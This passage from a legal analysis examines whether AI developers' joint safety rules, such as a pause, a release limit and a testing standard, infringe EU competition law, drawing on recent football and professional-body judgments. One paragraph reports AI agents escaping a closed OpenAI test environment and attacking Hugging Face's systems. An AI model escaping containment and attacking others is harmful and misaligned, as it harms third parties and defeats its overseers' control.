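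The developers could answer that courts have no experience of AI pauses and should not presume harm. That argument worked for the card fees in *Budapest Bank* but failed in *Lundbeck* (2021), where a drug company had paid makers of cheaper generic versions to stay off the market. The Court of Justice held that a restriction by object does not require an earlier case condemning the same type of agreement. Courts have plenty of experience of rivals agreeing to limit what they make, and a judge could treat a pause as a new example of this.

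The pause does not hurt new entrants directly, since a company outside the agreement could keep training and catch up. They face a greater risk from the testing rule and the release limit if these become conditions for doing business. As an example of a restriction by object, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and presses other companies not to sell products that do not meet it. The Developers' Association would come close to this if its members persuaded cloud companies not to host models that had not gone through the Intrusion Test.

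The release limit also has a gap that could lead a court to compare it to the skating and Superleague cases. A developer must hold its model back until an outside evaluator confirms that the safeguards work, but the rule does not say what evidence the evaluator needs, how quickly it must decide or how the developer can challenge a refusal. If the biggest developers chose the evaluator, they would indirectly influence when a smaller member could sell its product. In both cases the Court held that unchecked powers of this kind were restrictions by object, without proof that anyone had misused them.

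Safety claims can themselves be anticompetitive. *Hoffmann-La Roche* (2018) concerned an arrangement between Roche and Novartis over Avastin, a cancer drug that doctors also used as a cheap treatment for an eye disease. The Court held that companies restrict competition by object if they agree to spread misleading information about the drug's side effects, at a time of scientific uncertainty, to protect a more expensive product. The five developers would risk a similar finding if they exaggerated what the Intrusion Test proved about a cheap rival model.

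### What could keep a rule out of the category

The developers' best evidence would be the terms of the rule. A court judges an agreement's aims objectively, and a restriction that starts only when a test shows danger and ends when the danger is under control would be poorly suited to raising prices. The Court took a comparable approach in *Generics (UK)* (2020), another case about payments to makers of generic drugs, where it asked whether the payments had any explanation other than the companies' wish not to compete. It also accepted that proven benefits to competition could sometimes raise a reasonable doubt about the harm.

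The release limit does well on this approach. It applies only to a developer whose own model crosses the threshold, and that developer can return to the market sooner by building better safeguards, so the five can still compete on this. The joint pause does worse because it applies to all five and lasts twelve months whatever happens. If the developer that triggered it solved the problem in the third month, the other four would still have to wait nine more months, which would be difficult to justify.

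The developers would also rely on the unusual circumstances. Holland & Knight recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack shows that AI agents can harm other companies even during testing. But OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and its work on its next model without needing anyone's agreement, and an opponent would ask why the other developers could not do the same. *Tondela* is also different because the pandemic interrupted one football season, which had to finish at some point, whereas nobody can say when AI models will stop becoming more dangerous.

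The argument about trust is the most promising because it concerns competition and could therefore count at the object stage. Hospitals and banks will buy fewer AI systems if they fear the systems could be turned against them. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a review of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, argues that cooperation such as shared safety benchmarks can increase consumer trust and adoption. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and claims that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output.

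In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. If he is right, competition already rewards safety and the agreement adds little. The developers could respond that most victims of a break-in are not their customers, so the market does not reward safety enough. That is probably true, but it makes preventing break-ins a public-interest aim again, and such an aim does not decide whether the agreement restricts competition by object.

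One version of the trust argument avoids this difficulty. A disaster caused by one company's model could frighten customers away from all developers, including the careful ones, so each developer bears only part of the loss its carelessness causes. An agreement on minimum safety would protect the market as a whole, somewhat as stable squads protected the Portuguese league. The argument fits the testing rule and the release limit, which set a minimum standard for every developer. It fits the joint pause less well, because customers can trust a model without knowing that nobody is training a bigger one.

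### Designs for a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In Felstead's summary, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops work on it. The other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and find ways to control it, and they resume work when they meet defined safety thresholds.

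This restriction is narrower than the example joint pause because it covers only similar models and ends when the safety work is done. Both features would help under the object test because they tie the restriction to the danger. However, one developer's failed test would still stop its rivals' work, and a competition authority would find that part hardest to accept.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme and warn that competition law could be an obstacle. In the mildest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. There is then no agreement for Article 101(1) to prohibit, unless the developers' notices about pausing create a concerted practice. If a developer privately told its four rivals that it had stopped training, they would learn something valuable about its plans, and the Court presumes that companies remaining on the market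 use such information. A public notice would be safer, especially if it described the danger and left out the launch schedule.

In the second version, the developers sign an agreement to pause. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defection, would also prove an agreement between competitors. A written pause with penalties would likewise prove an agreement under EU competition law.

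The third version is meant to avoid this by having each developer sign a separate contract with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Separate contracts would probably not stop a European court from finding that the developers had coordinated. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system, whose operator sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. An auditor who agreed to coordinate pauses would also be at risk. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld a fine on a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel, although it did not sell the cartel's products.

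In the fourth version, the law requires developers to pause, and the companies then have much less left to agree on.

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation, and the one most like a pause is the Assist Clause. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. As a promise by one company, this is unlikely to infringe Article 101. If several rivals agreed that whoever fell behind would stop competing and help the leader, they would be agreeing on withdrawals from the market, which is roughly what the Irish processors did. Hua and Belfield admit that the clause could require a company to effectively shut down, but think the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify such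 sacrifices.

Hua and Belfield were optimistic in 2021 that careful drafting would keep most cooperation within the law. They suggested reducing the risk of an infringement either by taking an agreement outside Article 101(1) or by relying on an exemption under Article 101(3). The judgments of December 2023 narrowed the first option, so OpenAI's Assist Clause would need an exemption if a court classified it as a restriction by object. Their advice on sharing safety information and setting standards is less affected, because such cooperation is less likely to restrict competition by object.

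Hua and Belfield also call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter for AI companies". This helps developers argue that customers value safety, but it also means that an agreement fixing exactly how safe models should be would eliminate one thing developers compete on, as the car makers' agreement did.

### What officials and lawyers in Europe have said

Within days of Amodei's essay, European officials disagreed about slowing down. On 14 September 2026 Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, spoke at a public event in Madrid. According to Infobae's *Ribera defiende una regulación europea de la IA* (2026), she was very worried about the concentration of power among the digital giants and wanted AI governance that was transparent, safe and based on competitive markets. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial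 en la UE* adds that she remarked that two great rivals who get on terribly were asking the authorities to regulate AI.

Three days later she gave a speech, "Building a democratic, competitive and sustainable future for artificial intelligence", at Fordham University's competition conference in New York. In an extract published by the European Commission, she said that a key aim of her enforcement work had been to stop big technology companies from using their past dominance to get ahead in AI. Perlman reported that she also raised concerns that day about the need to regulate AI companies. Her wish for AI to rest on competitive markets is hard to reconcile with the case for a pause, whose advocates blame competition for making developers rush. An authority led by someone with Ribera's view would probably be slow to accept that a pause agreed between the biggest companies has a pro-competitive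 aim.

Levante-EMV's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, thought an agreement to slow development was unrealistic because somebody would always want to speed up. She preferred an international agreement on safety rules. The next day, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was much more supportive. She told the European Parliament that she would invite the main developers to discuss how to support the industry's efforts to pace frontier development, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

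Von der Leyen's invitation does not give developers permission to agree on a pause. National courts and competition authorities can apply Article 101 whatever the Commission's president thinks of a pause, and the Irish processors had acted on a study that their own government had asked for. Anthropic also does not seem to have approached the Commission straight away. When journalists asked whether the company had been in touch about its proposal, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said he was not aware of any such conversation, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. A developer could ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, which is available for new and unresolved questions, but the letter would not bind national courts.

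Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, points out that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before a model reaches the market, so an incident like the one at OpenAI may fall outside it. This matters to the object question because a court has to consider the regulatory framework. If the Act already required developers to stop training at a certain point, there would be little competition for a pause to restrict. Since it does not, developers are free to compete on training, and an agreement to stop takes that freedom away. The same gap could help them later if they have to show that the public needed the agreement.

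Mistral's complaint about incumbents consolidating their position is not very convincing as an objection to the joint pause, because a company outside the pause would have a year to catch up. It is a better objection to industry standards, which the biggest companies can write to suit themselves. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already asking for industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight, before Amodei's essay appeared. Mistral or a smaller company could reasonably ask to help write those standards.

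### Ranking the three rules

The joint pause carries the greatest risk and the testing rule the least. The table shows how changes in the terms could alter this.

| Rule | Restriction by object? | What would raise the risk | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | Unlikely | Pressing cloud companies to refuse models that have not taken the test | Publishing the score at launch, so that rivals do not learn the date early |
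| Release limit | Uncertain, but probably not | An understanding that no member will adopt a stricter threshold | Written criteria and a deadline for the evaluator |
| Joint pause | Probably | Talks about prices or launch dates during the pause | One cap for all five developers, and an end as soon as the safeguards work |

The joint pause has most of the features that worry competition authorities. The main rivals stop developing their product at the same time, for a fixed period, under caps that preserve the leader's advantage. Its public purpose cannot prevent a finding of restriction by object, and its benefits to competition are speculative. With the changes in the table, the developers could credibly argue that the pause has a different rationale, but a court would probably still begin by presuming harm, as happened with the Portuguese clubs.

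The testing rule is close to ordinary standard-setting. Under the Commission's guidelines, a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. The Developers' Association obliges its members to comply, so it cannot rely on this assurance. An authority would still have to examine the rule's effects, such as the evaluator's fees, and could not condemn the rule by its nature alone.

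The release limit is the hardest to classify. It is an agreement between rivals not to sell certain products, and the Commission has found such an agreement restrictive even when its aim was good. In 1999 it held that washing machine makers had restricted competition by agreeing to stop selling the least energy-efficient models, although it granted them an exemption. But the release limit does not stop anyone from training a better model, and it rewards the developer that makes its model safe first. If the five developers really had left each other free to be more careful, a court that looked closely at the terms would probably want to examine the limit's effects before condemning it.

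## Which bodies can rely on the exception?

If a court decides that a safety rule is not a restriction by object, the companies behind it can try to justify it under the Wouters exception. An opponent may argue that these companies cannot use the exception. The only two rules that the Court of Justice itself has upheld under it came from a bar association and the International Olympic Committee (IOC). In 2026 the Court accepted that a private federation can use the exception for rules that affect outsiders, and that a football league and its clubs can use it for an informal agreement. It has not decided whether competitors that do not belong to an association can use it.

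### Professional orders

Professional orders, which regulate a profession under a statute and which people normally have to join before they can practise, can clearly rely on the exception. The Dutch Bar did so successfully in *Wouters*. *Consiglio Nazionale dei Geologi* (2013) concerned an Italian code that required geologists to charge fees in keeping with the dignity of their profession. The Court left the Italian court to decide whether the code was necessary. The exception was unavailable to the Lithuanian notaries and Bulgarian lawyers in January 2024 because they had set common fees. The Court did not suggest that they were the wrong kind of body.

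A professional order does not need the exception when a state expressly gives it the power to make a rule and keeps control of that rule. The order then acts as a public authority, so Article 101 does not apply.

### The German football federation and the agents

Sports federations usually have no such power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2026) in *ROGON* concerned the German football federation (DFB), an umbrella body with more than 25,000 clubs and 7 million members. Its regulations on players' agents came into force in April 2015. The DFB addressed them to clubs and players, but they mainly affected agents. Agents had to register and sign a declaration accepting the DFB's jurisdiction and the rules of FIFA, the DFB and the German league. Clubs could not promise a player's agent a share of the money from selling him later, and agents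 could not earn commission on the transfer of a minor. The regulations also required disclosure of agents' fees and set penalties for breaches.

The consultancy ROGON, its founder and an Austrian agency sued the DFB in Frankfurt. The first court upheld only part of their claim. The appeal court ordered the DFB to stop requiring agents to submit to football's rules in order to register, and to let clubs pay commissions based on a percentage of later transfer fees. It left the other rules in place. Both sides appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the Court of Justice in June 2023 whether the exception could apply.

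The German judges doubted that the autonomy of sports federations could justify the regulations on its own. As they read the case law, the Court had applied the exception only to professional bodies that made rules under powers expressly conferred on them by law, and to the IOC and sports federations when they organised sport and ran competitions as part of their power over their own internal affairs. The agents were not members of the DFB, and the regulations affected a market upstream of the sport. The judges added that legal writers disagreed. Some thought the exception did not extend to rules about outsiders' business on a market with no direct connection to the matches, while others thought any material link to the proper conduct of a competition was enough.

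The Court rejected the German judges' view that the exception requires state authority. It explained that a body exercising public power does not act as an association of undertakings, so competition law does not apply to its rules. The German government had told the Court at the hearing that the legislature had given the DFB no such power. A lack of official authority therefore brings a federation's rules within Article 101, and cannot sensibly also disqualify them from the exception.

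The Court then found that none of the exception's conditions excludes rules that affect outsiders. A rule is not harmful by nature just because it affects agents who are not members. It can still pursue a legitimate aim, there may be no milder way to achieve that aim, and agents may still be able to compete with one another. The Court reasoned that clubs, players, agents and federations must cooperate to some extent, because all of them lose if matches become unattractive or broadcasters show them badly. A federation may therefore need rules that affect the whole "ecosystem" it regulates.

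The Court also cited its earlier cases on the fees of Italian geologists and Bulgarian lawyers, whose clients were outsiders too. This comparison is rather weak because almost every professional rule affects clients, and by 2026 the Court had held that public-interest aims could not justify the Bulgarian lawyers' fees.

The German judges had also asked whether a court must test every provision separately. The Court answered that a court should test together the provisions that share a distinct objective or produce a distinct effect. If the Developers' Association put all three example rules in one rulebook, a court would probably examine the testing rule and the joint pause separately, so good arguments for the testing rule would not justify the pause. But separating the Intrusion Test from the requirement to have an outside evaluator present would be artificial.

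The Federal Court of Justice still has to decide whether the agents' rules meet the conditions. The EU Court of Justice's formal answer covers only regulations that a sports federation adopts for its members. Its press release, *The regulations of the German Football Association (DFB)* (2026), describes the ruling just as narrowly. A week later, in *RRC Sports*, the Court extended the approach to FIFA's worldwide rules on agents.

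Other authorities had also been willing to apply the exception to private sports bodies. According to Wolters Kluwer, the German competition authority used the *Wouters* test when it examined the IOC's limits on advertising by Olympic athletes and their sponsors.

### A league acting with its clubs

The Portuguese clubs' no-poach agreement was less formal than the DFB's regulations. The club presidents agreed on it by videoconference, and the league announced it in a press release. The league is a private non-profit association that organises professional football under powers delegated by the Portuguese football federation. Its president attended the meeting, and the clubs seem to have had the league's support, although the Portuguese court still has to check this.

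The Portuguese competition authority and the European Commission argued that the exception covers only rules that count as decisions by an association. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Tondela* (*Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)*, 2026, paragraph 95). It held that the exception can apply to any conduct by which an association and its members coordinate, "irrespective of what form that coordination may take".

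In *Tondela*, the Court was discussing clubs that had acted with their league, and it mentioned the association in the same sentence in which it said that form did not matter. Lawyers can easily miss this because most of the attention went to the ruling on restriction by object. Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem*, which summarises the recent football cases, describes *Tondela* as being about an agreement between clubs and does not mention the league's part in it. If the clubs had acted without their league, the judgment would go a long way towards opening the exception to any group of rivals.

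Opponents of industry agreements will quote paragraphs 70 and 71 of the judgment, where the Court distinguished the clubs' agreement from the rules that sporting associations adopt under their statutes and recognised missions. The Court noted that under Article 101 each company is expected to decide its market policy independently, and concluded that the clubs' conduct "cannot be equated with such rules". The passage comes from the Court's discussion of whether the agreement restricted competition by object, and the Court did not rely on it when it considered the exception. Still, it suggests that a court will be more suspicious of an agreement that competitors devised themselves.

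### Rivals with no association

Five chief executives who informally agree on a release limit have no association, statute or league president. Two readings of the case law differ on whether they could invoke the exception.

On the narrow reading, the exception covers only bodies that regulate a profession or a sport. In *Superleague* the Court described it as applying to "rules adopted by an association such as a professional association or a sporting association". Ben Van Rompuy, who represented the skaters in their complaint against the ISU, writes on the Wolters Kluwer competition blog that this phrase can be read as excluding, for example, agreements between companies on sustainability standards. He thinks this limit is justified, because a body's quasi-legislative rules for its members call for a more intuitive test of means and ends than ordinary commercial agreements do. He reports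 that some other writers would accept only objectives with a basis in public law, so that somebody with democratic authority has chosen them.

This last argument is strong, because competitors who decide for themselves what the public interest requires are unelected and may benefit from what they decide. But the IOC was not elected either, and in 2006 the Court accepted its aims without asking who had authorised them.

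Supporters of the general reading can point to the wording of the judgments. In *ROGON* the Court held that "not every agreement between undertakings" that restricts freedom of action falls within the prohibition, and it said the same of decisions by associations and of concerted practices. Ten weeks earlier, in *Tondela*, it had mentioned only agreements and decisions. Concerted practices are the loosest form of coordination that Article 101 covers, and they do not require an association. The Court also introduced the phrase from *Superleague* with "in particular", which normally signals an example, so the phrase is less restrictive than it first appears.

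*Lupin* (2018) gives some further support for the view that the exception is not limited to associations. Lupin, a maker of generic medicines, had settled a patent dispute with Servier, another drug company, and promised not to challenge the patent or sell its own version of the drug. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court refused to apply the exception because the agreement aimed to keep a competitor off the market. If the exception were reserved for associations, the court could have rejected the argument much more simply, because Lupin and Servier were not one. But the judges may just have chosen the reason that came most easily from their discussion of ancillary restraints, so this evidence is only suggestive.

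The general reading is also more practical, because companies can quickly register an association. Under the narrow reading, the same release limit could qualify after five developers registered one but not before, so the test would depend on paperwork. When a court decides whether the rule is necessary and proportionate, it can still consider the features that defenders of the narrow reading could cite in favour of a real association, such as its procedures, its records and members who can object, as it does with other safeguards.

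The general reading therefore seems better, though no judgment has relied on it to place a rule outside Article 101(1). The sentence in *ROGON* is general, but the case concerned a federation, and the Court could still read it more narrowly. In January 2024, Weatherill warned in the comment section of the same blog of a strong new mood of scepticism about the legitimate role of private regulators. *Tondela* and *ROGON* suggest that private bodies can still rely on the exception despite this mood, although the Court left the final decision to national courts in both cases.

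### Rule-makers that also compete

A body that makes rules for a market and also sells something on it can use its rules to favour itself. The Court began dealing with this conflict of interest long before December 2023.

*MOTOE* (2008) began when a Greek non-profit association asked for permission to hold motorcycle races. Greek law allowed the ministry to authorise a race only with the consent of ELPA, the national automobile club, which organised races itself and made money from sponsorship and advertising. ELPA did not consent, so the association got no permission and sued the state for compensation. The Court held that a state cannot give a body in ELPA's position this power without restrictions, obligations and review, because ELPA could otherwise choose its competitors and set the conditions for their events.

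*Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013), or *OTOC*, applied a similar idea to a professional order. Portuguese accountants had to earn an average of 35 training credits a year, and their order reserved 12 of these for its own courses. It competed with other training providers for the remaining credits, but it also decided which of their courses counted. Rivals had to apply for approval at least three months before a course began, which made it hard for them to offer training on sudden changes in tax law. The order did not need approval for its own courses.

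The order argued that it was protecting the quality of accountants' work. The Court accepted that aim but held that the rules went further than necessary. The order could have assessed the quality of courses against clear, transparent, non-discriminatory and reviewable criteria that gave every provider equal access to the market. It did not matter that a statute had created the order and required it to organise training, because the order had also chosen to sell that training.

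*International Skating Union* and *Superleague* turned this idea into more detailed requirements for bodies that can authorise or punish their rivals. Such a body must publish clear and precise criteria in advance. It cannot demand more from rivals than from itself, or impose conditions that look equal but that a newcomer could hardly meet. Its procedure must be transparent, its penalties must be proportionate, and an independent body must be able to review its decisions effectively. Macfarlanes summarises *Superleague* as requiring objective, transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria.

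The Court considered the exception in *OTOC*, but today a court could classify an equally one-sided power as a restriction by object and therefore not consider the exception.

It is uncertain whether the same requirements apply to an association that sells nothing itself. FIFA, the ISU, ELPA and the accountants' order all competed in their own name, whereas only the members of the Developers' Association would compete. The conflict of interest seems hardly smaller, because five developers who decide whether a sixth can get a test certificate gain directly when it cannot. Article 101 also treats an association's decisions as a way for its members to coordinate. A careful association would assume that the requirements apply.

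### The AI industry's bodies and pacts

AI developers already cooperate on safety through several arrangements and are planning another. The arrangements differ a good deal in how closely they resemble a federation.

| Arrangement | Companies | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Safety work and industry standards | Standing association |
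| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Testing before release, incident reports, accreditation of auditors | Planned standing body, with no announced enforcement powers |
| White House accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight, regular meetings on standards | Voluntary commitments |
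| Paris call for AI safety and security | Ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Independent testing, early warnings, common technical standards | Joint declaration with six governments |

The Frontier Model Forum would probably count as an association of undertakings, since it brings rival developers together. If it recommended a common danger threshold and its members adopted that threshold, the recommendation and the members' conduct would fit the kind of coordination described in paragraph 95 of *Tondela*. The members could then argue for the exception even without a binding rule. The main doubt is whether the exception applies outside the professions and sport, and on the general reading it does.

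The planned Standards Authority looks much more like a regulator. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in mid-September that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would launch without government oversight, probably at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They based their plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms.

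The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is, because FINRA works under a federal statute and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Without such supervision, the Standards Authority would resemble the DFB more than FINRA. This is less of a problem after *ROGON* than it once seemed, because a private federation with no power from the state can still use the exception. But without supervision, the Authority would have to build the safeguards against self-dealing into its own rules.

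*OTOC* makes one feature of the Authority's plans risky. According to the fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays The Information's reporting, the Authority would accredit independent auditors, and its planners were still discussing whether it should also test models itself. If it did both and charged for its tests, it would be deciding which of its competitors could work, as the Portuguese accountants' order did. It could avoid the problem by leaving the testing to the auditors. If it wanted to run tests as well, it should have to meet the same published standards as everyone else, and somebody outside the Authority should check that it did.

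The planners have considered outsiders for the leading posts, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners had not yet approached all the candidates. Independent leaders would make it easier to show that the Authority did not serve its founders' commercial interests. An opponent would still look at who funded the Authority, who could dismiss the chief executive, and whether anyone with a vote had ties to a single developer.

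Suppose instead that an independent evaluator such as METR wrote the release limit, and the five developers agreed to obey it. The evaluator sells no models, so it has much less to gain from keeping one off the market, which would help the developers at every later stage. But their promise to one another would still be an agreement between rivals. If the narrow reading prevailed, they might struggle to use the exception, because the evaluator is not an association and the developers are not its members. They could reduce that risk by having the Developers' Association adopt the evaluator's threshold. The evaluator would also need to stay out of the testing business or open it to others, because the *OTOC* problem would arise again if only the evaluator could certify compliance with its own rule.

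An informal pact between chief executives has the weakest claim to the exception. According to Business Today, Altman hinted in a September interview that he was talking privately with other AI leaders. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the three companies did not need the government waiver that Anthropic had proposed to work together on safety. Whatever US law allows, that confidence would be premature under EU law if private talks led to a shared understanding about slowing down. The developers could invoke the general wording in *ROGON*, which refers to concerted practices, but they would need convincing evidence of what they had agreed, why each part was necessary and how anybody could challenge it. An unwritten understanding provides very little of this, so they would probably lose even if a judge let them use the exception.

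The two public declarations fall between an association and a private understanding. In the White House accord, the signatories promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials have since met the signatories to set dates for implementing the accord. The companies aim to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

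Each signatory can do these things alone, so they raise few problems under Article 101. The regular meetings are more sensitive. Meetings alone probably do not make six companies an association, which would normally have a common body that acts for its members. If the meetings produced a common release limit, the companies would be in the position the Court left open in *Tondela*, unless an association such as the Frontier Model Forum took part and endorsed the result.

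The signatories of the Paris call promised to develop and follow common technical standards, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had yet explained how they would enforce the promise. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which would help if the standards became binding, because a developer that disliked how it was treated as an outsider could at least ask to join.

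### Companies outside the rule

A private body cannot normally bind non-members. The DFB controlled agents indirectly, by telling clubs and players whom they could deal with. An AI association could use the same method on evaluators, cloud providers and companies that build products on its members' models.

Suppose the Developers' Association allows only accredited evaluators to attend the Intrusion Test. A small evaluation firm in Lisbon has no vote in the Association and loses business if it is not accredited. After *ROGON*, the firm's outsider status would not in itself prevent the Association from relying on the exception. The Association would have to show that accreditation was necessary for reliable results and that the firm was able to qualify under criteria it could read beforehand. This seems quite achievable, since an incompetent evaluator could let a dangerous model through.

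Rival developers are a harder case, because the agents in *ROGON* did not compete with the clubs. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations under the Standards Authority, although its standards could cover them once their models became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation, and it had not settled its membership rules. Some people in the industry worried that the Authority would create a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would struggle to help write the standards.

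The release limit shows how this could happen without any intention to exclude. It depends on whether safeguards can stop users from misusing a dangerous model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block suspicious requests and close accounts. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot, because users can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The condition would be hard for the first company to meet and perhaps impossible for the second, which resembles the hidden inequality that the Court warned about in *Superleague*.

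The developers' best reply is that the inequality comes from the danger. If criminals can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, a rule that ignored this would be pointless. This reply is convincing where tests show that the model could do serious harm. It would be much less convincing if the founders had set the threshold so low that it caught mainly open-source rivals' smaller models, while the founders' own models passed easily under safeguards that no outsider had examined.

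The Authority would also need some way to make outsiders comply. Google sells cloud computing as well as models, so an agreement among members not to host untested models could affect companies that had never joined. The DFB had power over agents because an agent cannot work in German professional football without dealing with its clubs and players. An AI developer refused by one cloud provider can try another, but that would help little if the main providers all followed the same rule. The closer the members came to controlling access to customers, the more their position would resemble the ISU's, and the more strictly a court would examine their criteria.

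The ecosystem argument from *ROGON* would also be hard to apply to AI developers. A football club needs opponents, and all clubs need people to watch their matches, whereas OpenAI could sell its models even if Mistral did not exist. AI developers depend on one another more narrowly, because one company's disaster could drive away everyone's customers. That shared risk gives outsiders a reason to want common safety standards, but not a reason to let the largest developers write them alone.

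## Does government involvement take a safety rule outside Article 101?

AI developers would not need the Wouters exception if their safety rule counted as an act of the state. Companies also avoid penalties for conduct while a law requires it. But if a government merely encourages an agreement, the companies remain responsible for it. Governments have so far done little more than encourage AI developers who want to slow down together.

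### Delegated public power and the Italian hauliers

Under paragraph 29 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ROGON v Deutscher Fußball-Bund* (2026), a private body acts as a public authority if it exercises powers typical of one, or if a member state has expressly given it regulatory power, obliges it to act in the general public interest and effectively controls it. Its binding rules then fall outside competition law. The German football federation had not been expressly given regulatory power.

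A body can have that power and still fail the other conditions, as happened in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *API v Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti* (2014). In 2005, after three decades of compulsory minimum and maximum tariffs, Italy let hauliers and their customers negotiate prices freely. From 2008 it partly reversed the reform by requiring customers to pay hauliers at least minimum operating costs, at first only under oral contracts and later under written ones too. The law gave road safety as a reason, presumably because a haulier who charges too little may skimp on maintenance or rest.

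Associations of hauliers and customers were allowed to agree on the minimum costs but did not, so the task passed to the Osservatorio, a ten-member body within an advisory council on transport. In November 2011 it adopted tables that covered fuel, tyres, tolls, insurance and drivers' wages. For a vehicle of up to 3.5 tonnes on a journey of 101 to 150 kilometres, the minimum was about 91 cents per kilometre. Oil companies, supermarket cooperatives and Italy's own competition authority challenged the tables in court.

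Based on how the Osservatorio worked, the Court of Justice concluded that it was an association of undertakings and that the tables amounted to price-fixing between competitors. Eight of its ten members represented associations of hauliers and customers. It decided by majority, and the state's representatives had no veto or casting vote. The law mentioned road safety only vaguely and did nothing to stop members from acting purely for their own industry. According to the minutes of one meeting, a member opposed a proposal because of his association's interests. No public authority reviewed the criteria or the figures.

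The road-safety argument also failed, partly because rules on drivers' hours protect the public more directly. The law exempted transport of up to 100 kilometres a day, which makes little sense if cheap haulage is dangerous. Hauliers also had no chance to prove that they could charge less and still obey every safety rule. The release limit avoids this last problem because a developer may release its model once an evaluator confirms that the safeguards work.

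The Court had accepted an earlier system of Italian haulage tariffs in *Centro Servizi Spediporto* (1995). In that system, a committee with a majority of public officials proposed the tariffs under criteria set by law, and the state approved them. In *Librandi* (1998), the Court added that the officials could lose their majority as long as the criteria remained and the state did not hand over its powers. The outcome therefore depends on what the law requires the body to protect and who makes the final decision.

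To give the Developers' Association this status for the release limit, Denmark would need a law stating precisely what the limit must protect, and a public authority that reviews the threshold of 20 networks and can replace it. Without that control, Denmark would repeat Italy's mistake. It would also break the Treaty, because EU countries may not reinforce the effects of anticompetitive agreements or leave economic regulation to private companies.

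Denmark would probably not be free to pass such a law anyway. The AI Act harmonises the rules for general-purpose models across the EU and gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce them. The EU would be the more natural source of delegated power, but the Court's test refers only to member states. The Court also held in *Meroni* (1958) that EU institutions may give private bodies only clearly defined executive powers under supervision, not wide discretion. The Commission could perhaps ask the Developers' Association to run the Intrusion Test, but it would have to choose the danger threshold itself.

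The planned Standards Authority would not come close to qualifying, since it would have no government oversight.

### Conduct that the law compels

Companies can also defend themselves by showing that a law left them no choice. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003). In 1923 Italy set up a compulsory consortium of match manufacturers, the CIF, and gave it the exclusive right to make and sell matches for the Italian market. The finance ministry set the price, and a committee divided production among the manufacturers, largely according to their existing shares. The Italian competition authority considered that manufacturers no longer had to belong to the consortium from 1994.

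A German manufacturer complained that it had trouble selling its matches in Italy. In July 2000 the authority found that the CIF and its members had infringed EU competition law. It separated what the law had required of them from what the law had only made easier and what they had done on their own initiative.

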